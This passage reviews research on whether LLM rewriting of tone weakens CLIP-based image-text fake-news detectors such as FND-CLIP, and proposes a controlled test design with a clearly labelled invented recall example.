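When Li and colleagues also planted false reports in the evidence for posts with generated images, LEMMA's accuracy fell from 68.9 to 41.9 percent and CMIE's from 72.4 to 66.8. (These figures are from the appendix. The main table for this test repeats numbers from the image test, evidently by mistake.)

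Other work supports the idea that wording matters less when a model can compare a claim with evidence. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested models on judging whether given evidence supported a scientific claim. Most models showed no significant loss of accuracy after a language model had polished the claims. But *Seeing Through Deception* (2025) tested 14 large vision-language models on 12,000 image-caption pairs and found that they often relied on superficial cues, including how polished the text was.

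### What is known about CLIP-based detectors

None of these studies measures how a complete change of tone affects a small CLIP-based image-text detector such as FND-CLIP or GAHR. The large losses come from text-only detectors, most of them tested on full articles rather than short posts. The results on swapped roles come from CLIP alone. Chen and colleagues tested image-text detectors, but those detectors did not use CLIP and the text was not completely rewritten. DriftBench covers larger systems that use evidence.

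The closest multimodal result comes from *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026). Its detector trains on neutral, formal and sensational rewrites of video captions, and its performance on two datasets drops when the rewrites are left out. This suggests that training on several styles can help a multimodal detector, but the result may not carry over to image-text detectors because videos also have sound and many frames.

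The claim that FND-CLIP is vulnerable to rewriting is therefore an inference. Rewriting would probably hurt its performance, because the detector gets most of its accuracy from text and its BERT encoder is the same kind of network that lost up to 25 points. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the image might compensate for part of the loss and the frozen BERT might respond differently from a fine-tuned one.

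A SheepDog-style loss would be easy to add. Because BERT and CLIP are frozen, each rewrite would need to be encoded only once, and the later layers could then be trained to give all versions of a post the same prediction. Those layers can only use the information in the frozen encoders' output, so the benefit might be smaller than for RoBERTa.

### A fair test

A direct test would use equal numbers of real and fake posts about new events and leave every image unchanged. One language model would rewrite every post, real or fake, once in a neutral tone and once in a sensational tone, without being given its label. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) reviews evidence that detectors tend to treat machine-written text as fake, so rewriting only the fake posts could make them easier to catch. Also testing a plain paraphrase of each post would show how much of any drop in performance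 comes from machine writing rather than tone.

The rules from MANTIS are a good basis for the rewrites. At least two people who do not know the labels should then check that each version matches the original on who did what, where and when, and on numbers, negations and certainty. If any version changes the claim, researchers should leave out all versions of that post and publish how many real and fake posts they removed.

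The results need to be separate for each class. Here is an invented example for 500 fake posts, of which the detector catches 450 in their original form:

| Version | Newly missed | Newly caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.90 |
| Plain paraphrase | 25 | 10 | 0.87 |
| Neutral tone | 60 | 10 | 0.80 |

The neutral tone lowers recall by 10 points. The 95 percent margin of error is about 3 points because the same posts appear in both versions. Paraphrasing alone accounts for 3 of the 10 points, so about 7 are due to tone. For real posts, the equivalent measure is how many more the detector flags when their tone is sensational.

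Running the text-only and image-only versions of the detector on the same posts would show how much the image reduces the effect of rewording. Recording the CLIP cosine similarity for each wording of a post would show whether tone affects the similarity weight. The test should also include small edits that make a true post false, such as swapping roles or changing the year, because a detector that ignored the text would also be unaffected by changes in style.
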